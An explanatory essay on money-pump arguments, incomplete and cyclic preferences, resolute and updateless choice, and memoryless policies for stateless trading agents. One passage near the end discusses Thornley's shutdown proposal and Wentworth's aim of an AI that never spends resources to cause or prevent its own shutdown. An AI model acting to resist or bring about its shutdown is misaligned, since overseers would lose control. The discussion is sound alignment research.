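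An updateless agent may also settle on different plans if it thinks for a second at one offer and a minute at the next. It has to estimate the consequences of its own policies, including the result of its own calculation, and according to LessWrong nobody yet has a proper theory of such estimates. The number of policies to search can also be enormous. With ten holdings and one possible swap from each to each of the others, there are 90 situations and more than 10²⁷ ways to answer yes or no in all of them. In practice a designer will usually search once, probably not exhaustively, and store the result as a list.

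### A driver who can't tell the exits apart

The agent's observations also have to show where it is in the series of choices. The absentminded driver, who gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both, lacks this information. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the average payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who could tell the exits apart would always get 4.

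Planning this at home is easy, but Piccione and Rubinstein found that the plan seems to go wrong on the road. A driver who follows it reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. On seeing an exit, the driver should therefore think it is the first with probability 0.6. Taking that figure as fixed, the expected payoff from here on is

0.6 [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4 [p + 4(1 − p)],

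which is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3. The driver seems to have a reason to leave more often. But a driver who reasons this way will do so at both exits, and continuing with probability 1/3 at each gives an average of only 1, no better than never leaving.

One comment on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) lets the probability of being at the first exit vary with p, as it should if the driver acts the same way at both exits. The best p then seems to be about 0.53, which actually gives an average payoff of 1.28. The commenter explains that this calculation counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, although each trip has only one payoff.

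Aumann, Hart and Perry (1996), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply to Piccione and Rubinstein that the considerations at home and on the road differ but that there is no paradox. On the road, they ask whether the driver would gain by changing the choice at the current exit while the choice at the other exit stays as planned. At p = 2/3, continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to deviate.

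Dai objects that this test is more complicated than the original plan and less reliable, since some choices pass it without being the best plan. If the driver can't randomize, neither plan passes, even though always continuing is clearly better than always leaving. A driver who always continues is equally likely to be at either exit and would gain by leaving now, which is worth 2 on average instead of 1. A driver who always leaves must be at the first exit and would gain by continuing. Dai's remedy is to remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out, so the driver never needs to estimate which exit it is.

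In the absent-minded driver problem, an agent that can't tell where it is still has a best policy, but its expected payoff is 4/3 instead of the 4 it could get if it knew. A stateless trader is partly in the same position, since it can't tell its first trip around a loop of trades from its hundredth.

### Refusing everything sets a floor

Refusing every offer is a policy, and it leaves the agent with what it had at the start. If another policy leaves the agent worse off in every case that its starting beliefs allow, refusing everything is strictly better, so that other policy can't be the best one. A best policy therefore never brings a sure loss, whoever makes the offers and in whatever order.

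The argument still works when the agent has preferential gaps and no single policy is best. The agent then has to choose a policy that no other policy strictly beats, which rules out any policy that guarantees a loss. In Chang's pump, the agent can't choose the policy that ends with A−, because refusing both swaps would keep A.

However, this guarantee only rules out policies that lose in every case, not those that lose in some cases and gain in others. It also depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If the agent assigned zero probability to meeting an exploiter, the policy it judges best may lose money to the first one it meets.

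Cyclic preferences can remove the floor, because there may be no best policy. In the three-item loop, if the exploiter charges only at the last swap, the agent can end up with A, B, C or A−, depending on its policy. It prefers B to A, C to B, A to C and A to A−, so whichever policy it considers, it prefers another. Dai's formula doesn't help, since no utility function can rank B above A, C above B and A above C.

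Gustafsson discusses a rule that still gives an answer in such cases, the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It excludes an option X if another available option beats both X and everything X beats. The rule excludes A− because the agent prefers A to both A− and C, and C is the only option that A− beats. It permits A, B and C. An agent that uses the rule once to choose a whole policy, and then follows that policy, never pays for A.

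Gustafsson shows that an agent that applies the rule afresh at each offer can still be money-pumped. It may accept the first two swaps in order to end up with C. When the exploiter then offers A− for C, A is no longer available, so the rule no longer excludes A− and the agent may take it. The rule stops the pump only if the agent follows the policy it chose at the start, and in this series that means refusing a swap it prefers. It refuses B if the policy ends with A, C if it ends with B, and A− if it ends with C.

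Endless offers cause a different problem, even for an agent with ordinary preferences. Gustafsson describes an exploiter who keeps offering the agent more money, on the condition that an agent who accepts every offer forever must give it all back and pay a little extra. Each later stopping point is better than the one before, but never stopping is a loss, so no policy is best. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent should turn down even the first offer, because any particular stopping point is arbitrary, and an agent that reached it would find no reason to stop there. An agent that follows a written rule doesn't need such a reason. If the agent can see its cash, the designer can write "stop at $1,000" and accept that the number is arbitrary.

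### Planning for California

Updateless choice can also protect an agent from money pumps when its preferences violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C, as long as the chance of C is the same in both. Because that chance is the same, it shouldn't affect the choice. Independence is one of the standard axioms behind the theory that rational agents maximize expected utility.

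Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have to decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting a job in California, which would suit him much better than either city and suit Alice about as well as Boston. They will move to California if he gets the job. Since Bob will probably do very well, they decide it is fair to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

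Garrabrant's approach in effect multiplies the expected utilities of the two people and compares the products. For illustration, suppose they have these utilities:

| Person | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Without California, Boston gives Alice 2 and Bob 4, for a product of 8, while Atlanta gives Alice 3 and Bob 2, for a product of 6. With an 80 percent chance of California, choosing Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.4, for a product of 18.48. Choosing Boston as the fallback gives Alice 2.0 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 17.6. Adding the chance of California reverses their choice between Boston and Atlanta, which violates independence.

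An exploiter can try to profit from this. Suppose the agent's current arrangement is to go to Boston if the job falls through. They pay the exploiter a penny to change it to Atlanta, which they think is the better plan. If the job then falls through, and they forget about California and compare only the two cities, they pay another penny to switch back to Boston, so they have paid two pennies for their original arrangement. If the job comes through, they still lose money, because they have paid a penny and then made the same move to California they would have made anyway.

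Garrabrant's couple refuse to pay the second penny because they are happy to go to Atlanta. They don't drop California from their reasoning when they learn that they can't go there, so they see no reason to change a plan that was originally fair. Garrabrant adds that they could refuse even if they had never made a plan. If the job had seemed certain and then disappeared overnight, they could still move to Atlanta because they would have planned to.

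*On The Independence Axiom* explains why this works. The post cites Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows from two principles together: the agent follows through on its plans, and each choice depends only on what is still possible. Following through protects the agent from the pump, so it can safely violate independence by dropping the second principle. The post also quotes Garrabrant's remark that the known arguments for expected utility assume that an agent stops caring about possibilities once it has observed that they didn't happen.

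Refusing to update doesn't by itself violate the independence axiom. Dai's formula adds up utilities over all possible histories, and if Alice and Bob simply added their utilities, they would plan for Boston whether or not California was possible. They violate independence because they care about fairness across possible outcomes, and following the whole policy keeps that concern from costing them money.

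An agent without memory must include the probability of California in its starting beliefs. With the numbers above, the couple should plan for Atlanta whenever that probability is above 25 percent. A stateless agent choosing between Atlanta and Boston can reach the same answer without remembering the job if it still uses the original 80 percent. If it uses the current facts instead, it sets the probability to zero, chooses Boston and pays the second penny.

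### A shop that tolerates an exploiter

Suppose a shop's clerk doesn't remember customers. The shop sells a jacket for $60 and pays $62 to anyone who returns one unworn, with the extra $2 meant to cover bus fare. Of a hundred customers, 99 are honest. They buy because the terms are generous, and each brings in an average profit of $5 after genuine returns. The other customer repeatedly buys a jacket and returns it, gaining $2 each time.

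These terms fail the score-function test, since each cycle leaves the shop with the same jacket and $2 less. But the honest customers bring in $495. If the alternative is strict terms that earn nothing from them, the lenient terms leave the shop better off as long as the exploiter runs no more than 247 cycles, which would lose the shop $494.

A designer who chooses the policy by expected profit may therefore knowingly write a rule that an exploiter can pump. This is consistent with the floor argument, because the shop loses only if the exploiter is persistent enough. If the number of cycles is uncertain, its average has to stay below 247.5.

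However, the lenient terms should be compared with the best safe rule, which may not be the strict terms. Suppose the shop refunds exactly $60. Nobody can pump it, and perhaps 79 of the 99 honest customers still buy, which brings in $395. The lenient terms then earn more only if the exploiter runs fewer than 50 cycles. If each cycle takes ten minutes and the sale lasts one eight-hour day, the exploiter can run 48 cycles and take $96. The lenient terms then earn $399, $4 more than the $60 refund. If the sale continues for a second day, they earn less unless new honest customers keep arriving.

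The clerk can't tell when to stop accepting returns, because the 248th looks the same as the first. The rule "accept the first 50 returns from each customer" would solve the problem, but it isn't a stateless policy, because the clerk would have to remember earlier returns. So the policy's success depends on how well the designer predicted the exploiter's behavior before the sale.

That behavior depends on the policy. An exploiter who learns that the terms never change has good reason to keep going, and may tell friends. Dai's method accounts for this by counting a policy's effects on everyone who predicts or reacts to it. In an example on LessWrong, such reactions favor a strict policy. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. After a small theft, carrying out the threat would leave Alice worse off than letting the theft go. But if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out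 their threats, the policy is worthwhile because Alice seldom has to act on it. Similarly, a shop that refuses some returns it would be glad to accept may gain more by deterring exploiters than it loses on the refusals.

### Six ways of being resolute

The shop's terms apply because somebody set them earlier, and a resolute agent likewise follows a plan because it adopted the plan earlier. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of what this means and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. In the three-item loop, the accounts give different explanations of why an agent that planned to keep C turns down A−, even though it prefers A− to C.

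The Counter-Preferential Approach is the simplest. The agent prefers A− but follows its plan anyway. Gustafsson objects that choosing against one's own preference is irrational, since an overall preference already includes everything the agent cares about. A defender might say that the plan serves the agent's ends, because following it is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason when the agent made the plan, but at C the alternative is A−, which the agent prefers.

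On the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants A−. This stops the pump, but Gustafsson points out that it concedes the argument, because having to change preferences to avoid exploitation counts against the original ones. The approach also adds a choice that the original problem didn't include, since the agent can now turn down an offer at the start either with or without changing its preferences. An exploiter could also arrange for the change to cost so much that the agent wouldn't make it.

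On a third account, the Constraint Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan can still break it, even if they never do. Like changing one's preferences, removing one's later options would be an extra option at the start, and an exploiter could attach a cost to it.

Under the Second-Order Approach, the agent still prefers A− to C, but it also has a higher-level preference for being steadfast that overrides this one. Gustafsson answers that any preference strong enough to decide the choice is one of the agent's overall preferences, which are the ones the axioms apply to, so there is no need for two levels.

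The Fine-Grained Approach accepts that point and builds the plan into the outcomes. The agent prefers A− to C, but it prefers "C, having kept to the plan" to "A−, having broken it." Gustafsson asks why the agent would care about this when it holds C. He argues that its reasons for the plan no longer apply, and that having once decided something isn't itself a reason. Wanting to avoid being pumped isn't a good reason either, because the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. Without some limit on how finely one may describe outcomes, any series of choices would count as rational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could have a preference between them. The defender of resolute choice in *On The Independence Axiom* makes a similar complaint against the other side: if people can always describe outcomes finely enough to save the independence axiom,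 no behavior could violate it.

Under the less demanding Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers to depart from its plan, but it blocks Chang's pump. An agent that planned to swap A for B and stay there has no preference between B and A−, so it keeps B. The approach resembles the Caprice Rule, which also settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Gustafsson doesn't object to an agent that behaves this way, but denies that rationality requires it. If the agent has no preference for following the plan, it is hard to see why departing from it would be irrational. The agent's only reason for not planning to take A− was that keeping A was better, and A is no longer available.

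### What a built-in rule does to the preferences

A rule that a designer writes into a stateless agent comes closest to the Constraint Approach. Gustafsson's main objection is that people can still break their plans, but a program that checks a fixed list before every trade can't accept a swap that the list forbids. The objection about costs is also weaker, because an exploiter can't charge for a commitment that the designer made before the exploiter arrived.

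Gustafsson's remaining point is that the agent no longer faces the problem in the money-pump argument, where the trader can accept or refuse every offer and chooses according to its preferences. The rule stops the pump for an agent that can't accept A−, but this doesn't show that cyclic preferences are harmless to a trader who can.

Whether the agent still has its original preferences depends on what a preference is. Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank the options in one's mind if one compared them. Suppose one part of a program still ranks A− above C, but another part blocks the swap. By this definition, the program still has the preference but as a whole acts against it, as in the Counter-Preferential Approach.

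If choices are the evidence for preferences, as they were for Davidson and colleagues, a stateless agent with a built-in rule against swapping C for A− no longer prefers A− to C. A resolute agent with a memory can show that it still has this preference, because it refuses the swap only if it has already given up A and accepts it otherwise. A stateless agent can't tell these situations apart, so it has to refuse in both, and none of its choices between A− and C reveal the preference that the rule overrides. For a stateless agent with cyclic preferences, a built-in rule therefore amounts in practice to replacing at least one of those preferences.

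With gaps, by contrast, a rule that requires the agent to swap A for B at no charge and never to swap B for A− violates none of the agent's preferences. It works like the Conservative Approach, except that the agent has no choice about following it. An observer will conclude that the agent ranks B at or above A, so the rule has in effect filled the gap while leaving every strict preference intact.

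The best reply for designers is to concede that one of the agent's preferences has been replaced and deny that this matters. Gustafsson asks whether certain preferences are rational, while designers want an agent that does well for its owner. If cyclic preferences would lose money, replacing one of them is an improvement. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such puzzles are about something like cooperating with one's past self, and that decision theory doesn't have to account for this. For a stateless agent, the designer takes the place of the past self. A clerk has a reason to follow the shop's terms because the clerk works for the shop, even if Gustafsson is right that one's own old decision gives one no reason to act now.

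In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley sums up Gustafsson's case as a dilemma in which a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them. The post's author gives a more ambitious reply, that an agent can care about the whole course of events rather than each step. That preference stays the same throughout, and every step of the plan serves it, so the agent does neither. This fits a designer well. The shop's owner cares about the takings at the end of the sale, and paying $2 to an obvious exploiter can serve that goal without any change of mind.

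The reply works only if preferences over whole courses of events contain no cycles. Suppose the owner of a trading agent has the preferences of the three-item loop and tells the agent to stop trading once it holds C. The agent never pays to go back to A. But when the agent hands over C at the end of the day, the owner will pay a dealer to swap C for A, then pay again for B and again for C.

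## What is given up with memory and without it

A trader that remembers what it has turned down can block Chang's pump without a price list, a ranking or a plan. Once it has given up A for B, it refuses A−, because it could have kept A. Comparing this trader with a stateless one shows which trades an agent misses because it has no memory and which it would have to miss anyway because of its preferences.

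### The Caprice Rule

Thornley took the name "Caprice" from a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. Under Thornley's rule, an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series ends in something it strictly prefers. It may choose any of the remaining series.

Under the rule, the agent doesn't settle on anything strictly worse than an option it turned down earlier, which protects it from Chang's pump. It also doesn't settle on anything strictly worse than an option it can still reach, so it won't keep A if it knows that swapping A for B leads to an offer of A+.

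Gustafsson objected that resolute choice requires an agent with cyclic preferences to choose against one of those preferences to keep its plan. Thornley proves that the Caprice Rule never requires choosing against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

Suppose an agent gave up A, knowing that it would then have to take either B or C. The rule cannot make it choose against a strict preference. To force such a choice, the rule would have to exclude B for being worse than A and leave only C, although the agent prefers B to C. But an agent with transitive preferences that ranks A above B, and B above C, must also rank A above C. Both options would then be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A.

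The argument extends to any finite number of options. If the rule allows one option and the agent strictly prefers a second available option, the rule must allow the second too, since anything better than the second would also be better than the first. The agent can keep moving to better options until nothing available is better, and the rule allows the option it reaches.

A trader that can always refuse an offer doesn't need foresight to follow the backward-looking half of the rule. Suppose its current holding is no worse than anything it has given up or refused. If a new offer is worse than one of those earlier options, the trader refuses. It can't prefer that offer to its holding, because then its holding would also be worse than the earlier option. If the offer is not worse than any earlier option and the trader strictly prefers it to its holding, it accepts, and its new holding is again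 no worse than anything it has given up or refused. In all other cases either reply is fine. The trader therefore never loses to a money pump, even if every offer surprises it. It needs foresight only to collect gains such as A+.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, applies the same idea to whole plans. It builds on Bradley's strong maximality, which removes any option that another option beats. At each step, the agent applies this test to the plans still open to it, then drops any remaining plan that another plan beat at an earlier step.

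In Chang's pump, the agent starts with three plans: keep A, swap to B and stay, or swap to B and then to A−. It prefers the first to the third. If it swaps to B, keeping B and taking A− both pass the test, because it has no preference between them. The second condition then rules out A−, because the agent preferred keeping A at the start. This condition only chooses among plans the agent already finds acceptable, so the agent never acts against a preference.

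Petersen checks the rule for three kinds of planner, including a naive one, which picks a plan, takes one step and then plans again from scratch. With this rule, the naive planner never regrets its earlier steps, because it only accepts later plans that it would also have accepted at the start. This also holds when chance is involved, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the planner plans to do after it.

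A sophisticated planner works backward from the last choice. Strong maximality alone doesn't prevent this planner from missing out on gains, but the dynamic version does. The proof also covers cases in which a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's later choices. A resolute planner is the easiest case, since it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

An agent needs a record of what it has turned down to follow the backward-looking half of the Caprice Rule, and a forecast to follow the forward-looking half. It needs a map of the whole decision problem to follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, including the branches it has already passed, with its current position marked. An agent with no memory could follow this second rule if someone gave it such a map at every offer, but not if it saw only its current holding and the offer.

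### A gap ten dollars wide

Suppose an agent strictly prefers whichever of A and B comes with at least $10 more than the other, and has no preference when the difference is smaller. It is then undecided about any swap priced between −$10 and $10, where a negative price means that the dealer pays the agent. This gives a $20 range of prices for swapping A for B and another $20 range for swapping back.

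The inertia rule refuses every offer in both ranges.

In a completion, B can be worth any fixed amount d more than A, as long as d lies between −$10 and $10. The agent then buys B at any price up to d, which covers 10 + d dollars of the first range. It swaps back only when paid at least d (or, if d is negative, at any price up to −d), which covers 10 − d dollars of the second. The total is always $20 out of $40, or half. No safe price list for a stateless agent can do better, because the price ceilings on the two swaps must sum to zero or less. Here they already sum to zero, so raising one by a dollar means lowering the other by a dollar.

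Under the Caprice Rule, the agent may accept any first offer on which its preferences are undecided. Suppose it pays $6 to swap A for B. It could have kept both A and the $6, so it will swap back only if it is paid at least $6. Its preferences are undecided on offers to swap back that range from paying $10 to receiving $10, but of these it can now accept only those that pay it $6 or more. The same is true of an agent that completes its preferences by valuing B at $6 more than A.

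So memory lets the agent make one trade without restriction. If the price of that first trade is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the agent can then accept, on average, half of the undecided offers to swap back. In total, it can accept prices across $30 of the two ranges' combined $40, compared with $20 for a completion and nothing for inertia.

This freedom can be worth money. Suppose an agent holds A, and a dealer offers it B for A plus $6, then offers A plus $7 for B. An agent that follows a completion makes the $1 profit only if it values B at between $6 and $7 more than A. If the difference is smaller, it refuses the first swap, and if it is larger, it refuses the second. An agent with a record may accept both swaps, whatever it expected beforehand, although without foresight nothing requires it to.

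The record can be tiny. With two goods, the agent has to remember only the best terms on which it could have had the good it doesn't hold. After it pays $6 for B, those terms are A and $6 more than it has now. If prices are in whole dollars, only 19 such terms can matter, from $9 less to $9 more. Adding the case in which nothing on the record matters gives 20 possibilities, which fit into five bits. With more goods, the agent needs one figure for each good it doesn't hold, because a lower figure for the same good adds nothing. A completion also needs about one number per good, but a designer writes those numbers once, whereas the agent with a record has to update its own after every offer.

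The agent must also add outside income to every option on its record, because otherwise that income can hide trading losses. Suppose it pays $6 for B and then earns $20 from a job. If it compares its new position with "A and the cash I had before", going back to A for $9 looks fine, since it would still have $5 more than it started with. But it would have earned the $20 anyway, so it has lost $15 on the two trades.

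An agent with memory also misses some trades. Suppose it holds A and turns down B at $2. A week later B costs $5. The agent has no preference between A and B at that price, but the Caprice Rule forbids it to buy because it could have had B for $2. An agent whose completion values B at $6 more than A would buy at either price. The agent with memory is like a shopper who missed a sale and now refuses to pay full price, even though the goods have not changed. A dealer could exploit this by making a cheap offer that the agent is likely to refuse, to keep it from buying elsewhere later.

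### Five defenses, three series of offers

Thornley calls Chang's pump the single-souring money pump because its last option is a slightly worse version of A. The table compares the defenses on that pump, on the single-sweetening case (where B leads to A+), and on the three-item cycle at $1 a swap. The agent starts with A each time. The entries for updateless selection are for an agent whose starting beliefs include the offers it will get.

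| Defense | What the agent needs | Single-souring pump | Single-sweetening case | Three-item cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Nothing | Keeps A | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Inertia rule | Its holding | Keeps A | Keeps A | Loses $3 per trip |
| Completion | Its holding and a stored ranking | A or B | A, B or A+ | No completion exists |
| Updateless selection | Its holding and a forecast made in advance | A or B | B or A+ | No best policy |
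| Caprice Rule | A record, plus foresight for gains | A or B | B or A+ | No reply satisfies the rule |

The defenses differ more in the sweetening case than in the souring pump, where all five avoid A−. A completion gets A+ only if it ranks B between A and A+. If it ranks B below A, the agent never makes the first swap. Updateless selection and the Caprice Rule both guarantee that the agent doesn't end up with A, but only if the agent knows about the second offer. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule without foresight can end up with A, B or A+, like an agent with a completion. Memory of past offers makes no difference here, because the agent has no past offers to remember when it decides whether to give up A.

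The memory-based rules also fail on the three-item cycle. The agent starts with A and $10, and pays $1 for B, which it prefers to A. Then the exploiter offers C for another dollar. Accepting leaves the agent with C, which it likes less than the A it gave up, and refusing leaves it with B, which it likes less than the C it turned down. Thornley's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes transitive preferences. Dynamic Strong Maximality also fails here, because each of the three items is worse than another, so the rule excludes all of them. Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent, which cyclic preferences are not.

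An agent with a memory could still limit its losses with a cruder rule, such as never paying for something it has already owned. In Gustafsson's opening version of the cycle, the first two swaps are free and only the last costs money, so this rule would stop the pump before the agent loses any money. But the rule does this by making the agent refuse a swap it strictly prefers, as a stateless rule does.

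### When the second offer is uncertain

Wentworth objects to the Caprice Rule because even an agent with foresight may not know which trades it will get. When somebody offers John and David anchovy for mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the first swap as a lottery. If the chance of the second offer is one half and the agent would accept it, swapping A for B is a lottery with an even chance of B or A+. The agent compares that lottery with A, and if it has no preference between them, it may keep A without making a mistake.

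A commenter argued that the agent should make the swap because it is sometimes better and never worse. Half the time the agent would get A+ instead of A, and the other half it would get B, which it doesn't rank below A.

Thornley shows that this principle leads to a cycle. Take a fair coin and the ten-dollar gap, and consider these four options:

- B for certain.
- B minus $1 on heads, A plus $1 on tails.
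- A for certain.
- A minus $1 on heads, B plus $1 on tails.

The first option is better than the second on heads, the second is better than the third on tails, the third is better than the fourth on heads, and the fourth is better than the first on tails. In each comparison, the agent has no preference if the coin lands the other way. An agent that always prefers what is sometimes better and never worse would therefore prefer each option to the next and the last to the first. The argument uses the same coin for all four comparisons, although the commenter suspected that it lines up the coin differently in each.

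An agent with gaps can't adopt the principle as a general preference without becoming vulnerable to money pumps. This counts in favor of letting it keep A, but it doesn't show that keeping A is a good policy for the agent's owner, who may know that the second offer nearly always comes.

### Does remembering fill the gaps?

If an agent remembers its choices and sticks to them, the gaps in its preferences may gradually disappear. Wentworth thinks the Caprice Rule works this way. Each time the agent chooses between two options without preferring either, it in effect adds a preference, along with everything that follows from it. Wentworth compares this to lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a value only when it needs it. On this view, it makes no difference to the agent whether it signs a contract that completes its preferences at the start or completes them along the way.

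Thornley partly agrees. The agent's behavior becomes complete only after it has faced a wide enough range of choices, which may take a very long time or never happen. Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no particular reason to protect them. If somebody turned its gap between A and B into a preference for A, it would then choose A, and it doesn't mind that outcome now.

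To show that a Caprice agent can behave differently from one with complete preferences, Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, trades B for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. The Caprice rule allows all three choices. An agent with complete preferences that makes the first two trades must find A and B equally good, so it must prefer B+ to A and accept the third trade. The commenter replies that an agent that ranks A above everything else could make the same choices if it foresaw that it would get A back, since it would still end up with A.

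Both points are correct, and the disagreement is about whether to look at one series of choices or at everything the agent would do. Almost any single history fits some ranking, given the right forecast, but what the agent would do in other histories is much harder to fit. A stateless agent with a price list has no such escape, because it answers each offer on its own. If it gives up A for B at no charge, it also gives up A for B plus money. Thornley's sequence is therefore possible for an agent with a record but not for one with a price list.

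In the example with the ten-dollar gap, the agent's record of past choices limits what it will pay for later swaps. After it swaps A for B and back at no charge, it won't pay anything for either swap, so its limits are those of a completion that values A and B equally. If it then declines B plus $9, it will take B only with at least $9 on top, and after taking B on those terms, it would pay up to $9 to swap back. Its limits are now those of a completion that values A at $9 more. At every moment after the first choice, the most the agent will pay matches some completion, as Wentworth's argument suggests. But unlike an agent with a completion, it may refuse offers within those limits, and its limits can move when it does.

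*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses "trammelling" to mean that the set of options an agent finds acceptable shrinks as it makes more choices. Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the whole series of choices in advance. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then carries it out. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice of the hay was still arbitrary.

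Wentworth replies in the comments that this only moves the trammelling to the start. After the first moment, he argues, the agent acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits its plan, and not knowing the ranking beforehand doesn't change this. Petersen answers that one choice reveals little. An agent offered A, A+ and B may pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so the first pick doesn't show that it ranks B higher.

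This matters for Thornley's proposal about shutting down AI systems. Wentworth wants an agent that never spends resources to bring about or prevent its own shutdown, so he cares about what the agent does. Petersen cares about which options the agent would be willing to swap, because in Thornley's proposal, the desired behavior follows from that willingness together with further conditions. Petersen has not yet worked out how an agent that met all of these conditions would behave, so the exchange does not resolve Wentworth's main worry.

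Petersen also has formal results for agents that don't know what choices are coming. Trammelling doesn't occur if the later choices contain no new options, and it is limited if they do. Suppose the options fall into classes such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. However many choices the agent faces, the number of options among which it can still choose arbitrarily is never smaller than the number of classes.

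The theorem assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it can compare x with z. The ten-dollar gap breaks this assumption because the agent can compare A with A plus $20, and A plus $20 with B, but not A with B. So the limit on trammelling applies only to goods that stay incomparable no matter how much money is added to one of them.

After paying $6 for B, the agent can still choose freely between A with its original money and B with $6 less. If a dealer then offers A plus $15, an agent with a ten-dollar gap has to accept, since the offer beats everything it has had so far. An agent with an unbridgeable gap can accept or keep B. So even under Petersen's rule, an agent with a narrow gap is no longer free to keep B once an offer is good enough.

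### Two copies with separate records

A fixed rule has one clear advantage over a record. Suppose an owner runs two copies of the same trading program, both following the Caprice Rule with a ten-dollar gap. The first copy holds A and the second holds B. A dealer trades B to the first copy for its A plus $6, then trades A to the second copy for its B plus $6. Each copy has made only one trade, which the rule permits as a first offer. The owner still has one A and one B but is $12 poorer.

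Nothing looks wrong in either copy's record. The first copy could have kept A and $6 and now has B, which it doesn't rank below A and $6 together. The second could have kept B and $6 and now has A. The dealer could take almost $20 from the pair by charging just under $10 for each swap. At $6 a swap, a thousand such pairs would lose $12,000.

Copies that share one completion can't lose money this way. The first copy pays $6 for B only if the ranking values B at least $6 above A, and the second pays $6 for A only if the ranking values A at least $6 above B, which can't both be true. More generally, no trade that the shared rule accepts can lower the total of all the copies' cash and the scores of everything they hold. So if the copies together end up with the goods they started with, they have at least as much cash as before, regardless of which copy holds what and how many trades took place.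 The copies don't need to communicate for this to work.

The owner could also connect the copies' records, but this would take a record of their joint holdings. Sharing their lists of refused options isn't enough, because the option that the owner lost, "one A, one B and $12 more", is on neither list. A joint record could get large, since twenty copies that each hold one of ten kinds of goods have about ten million possible joint holdings. A simpler fix is for the first copy that trades to announce its price and for the others to adopt it. The copies then have a completion, chosen only at the first trade, but a dealer who reaches two of them at the same moment can still trade with both before the announcement arrives.

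Restarts cause the same problem for a single copy. An agent that loses its record every night may pay $6 for B on Monday and $6 for A on Tuesday, though it still has its written price list.

### Memoryless policies in general

The stateless trader faces a special case of a problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent's actions earn rewards and change the state of the world, but the agent sees only an observation, which may be the same in different states. A memoryless policy picks an action from the current observation alone. The trader observes only its holding and the current offer. It can't see the rest of the state, which includes what it gave up earlier and what the dealer plans to offer next.

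*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, gives the classic example of how much this can cost. An agent has two actions and moves between two states that look the same to it. In each state, one action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R in one state costs R in the other. With R at $10, and ignoring the discount that Singh and colleagues put on later rewards, the results of a hundred rounds are as follows.

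| Agent | Total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | $1,000 |
| Alternates between the two actions | At least $980 |
| Tosses a fair coin each round | $0 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −$980 at best |

All of these differences grow without limit as R increases. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's reward by an unlimited amount, that the best random policy can beat the best fixed one by any margin, and that both can fall far short of what an agent that sees the state can get. They mention the alternating policy but set it aside because the agent would have to remember how much time had passed. However, a stateless agent that can see whether the minute on a clock is odd or even can alternate without remembering anything.

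The example is harsher than most trading problems. A trader that sees its holding can tell apart the states that matter most, and refusing every trade always prevents a loss. A trader that sees only the offer is closer to the example, since it can't tell whether it has A or already has B.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. The problem is NP-complete when the policy can't randomize, a result that Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, credit to Littman's 1994 paper on memoryless policies and earlier work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. Choosing which swaps to refuse so that no loop is left, while giving up as little as possible, is NP-complete too.

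Their own result is that finding the best randomized policy is NP-hard, even for a "blind" agent, which sees nothing and draws each action from the same lottery. They start from a network of points, some of them linked. The decision problem has one state and one action for each point, and each action moves the agent to the state it names. The agent pays whenever it names its current point or one linked to it. It pays least by spreading its lottery over the largest set of points with no links between them. Apart from a fixed amount, the lowest possible cost is 1 divided by the size of that set, and finding that size is a well-known NP-hard problem. A blind agent that doesn't randomize is easy to optimize by comparison, because a computer can try each action in turn.

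For traders, these results apply to finding the best rule against a forecast of offers, not to checking whether a rule is safe, which the score-function test does quickly. A designer who can't find the best rule can therefore still make sure that nobody can pump the one in use.

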